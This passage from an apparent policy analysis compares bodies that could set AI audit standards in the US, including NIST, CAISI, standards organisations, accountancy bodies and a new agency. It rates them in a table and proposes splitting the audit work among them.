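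The White House could also have an industry self-regulatory organisation set safety and security standards. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the president's new Super Intelligence Force with three other officials, may let industry leaders set one up, according to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). US stockbrokers have such an organisation, FINRA, which writes rules and fines members, but a federal regulator with legal powers supervises it. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it could not supervise an AI version in the same way.

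A new public agency could have powers that none of these bodies has, including the power to demand records. The Brennan Center argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Some lawmakers have instead discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security. But moving the centre wouldn't protect it from the White House, and Garcia and Siegel Singh's doubts about the independence of federal agencies apply here too. Existing agencies can also lose capacity quickly. The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, although the June order gives CISA some of the testing.

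The ratings below are judgements about who could set audit practice in the next few years.

| Body | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's laboratories | High in measurement, lower in auditing organisations | Moderate: no fees from the companies audited, but subject to political direction | Moderate | Wide influence, no power to compel |
| CAISSI | High in frontier models, but a small staff | Low at present | Potentially fast, but short of money and a permanent director | Developers that volunteer |
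| ISO/IEC, CEN and CENELEC | High in management systems, mixed in testing | Moderate: many countries, strong industry presence | Slow | Widest, with legal effect in Europe |
| Accountancy bodies | High in evidence and reporting, low in AI | Moderate: strict rules, but members sell audits | Moderate | Wide, through existing clients |
| Private institutes | High in a few risks | Varies with donors and access | Fast | Narrow |
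| Competing IVOs | Varies | Low if developers choose and pay them | Fast once licensed | Only developers the law covers |
| Industry self-regulatory body | High | Low without a supervisor | Fast | Its members |
| New public agency | Must be hired | Depends on the law that creates it | Slow to start | Potentially all developers in the country |

### Dividing the work

No body in the table does well on everything, so there is a case for giving each the part it does best. For the pharmacy chatbot, NIST could publish a method for sampling questions, checking graders and calculating an upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers. It could also compare results from laboratories that use the method. Accountants could supply the forms of audit opinion. A pharmacy regulator would decide whether 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 is tolerable, an accreditation body would check the laboratories, and a law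 or an insurer would require the audit. The encryption programme already separates some of these jobs, though there NIST also decides whether a product passes.

This arrangement would keep NIST out of decisions about how much harm is acceptable. It would also limit the damage from political pressure, because outside statisticians can check a published method even if they distrust the agency that wrote it. The main danger is that the work stalls when one body can't act, as happened with the voting machine guidelines.

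NIST's laboratories are therefore the best available choice to lead on methods for auditing ordinary products, and they could start without a new law. The case for NIST is weaker for frontier developers. No established regulator sets a limit on the risks from their models, and good audit methods depend on confidential access that CAISI has and the laboratories mostly lack. NIST could lead credibly on these audits only if CAISI had much more money, stable leadership and the right to publish its findings about American models.
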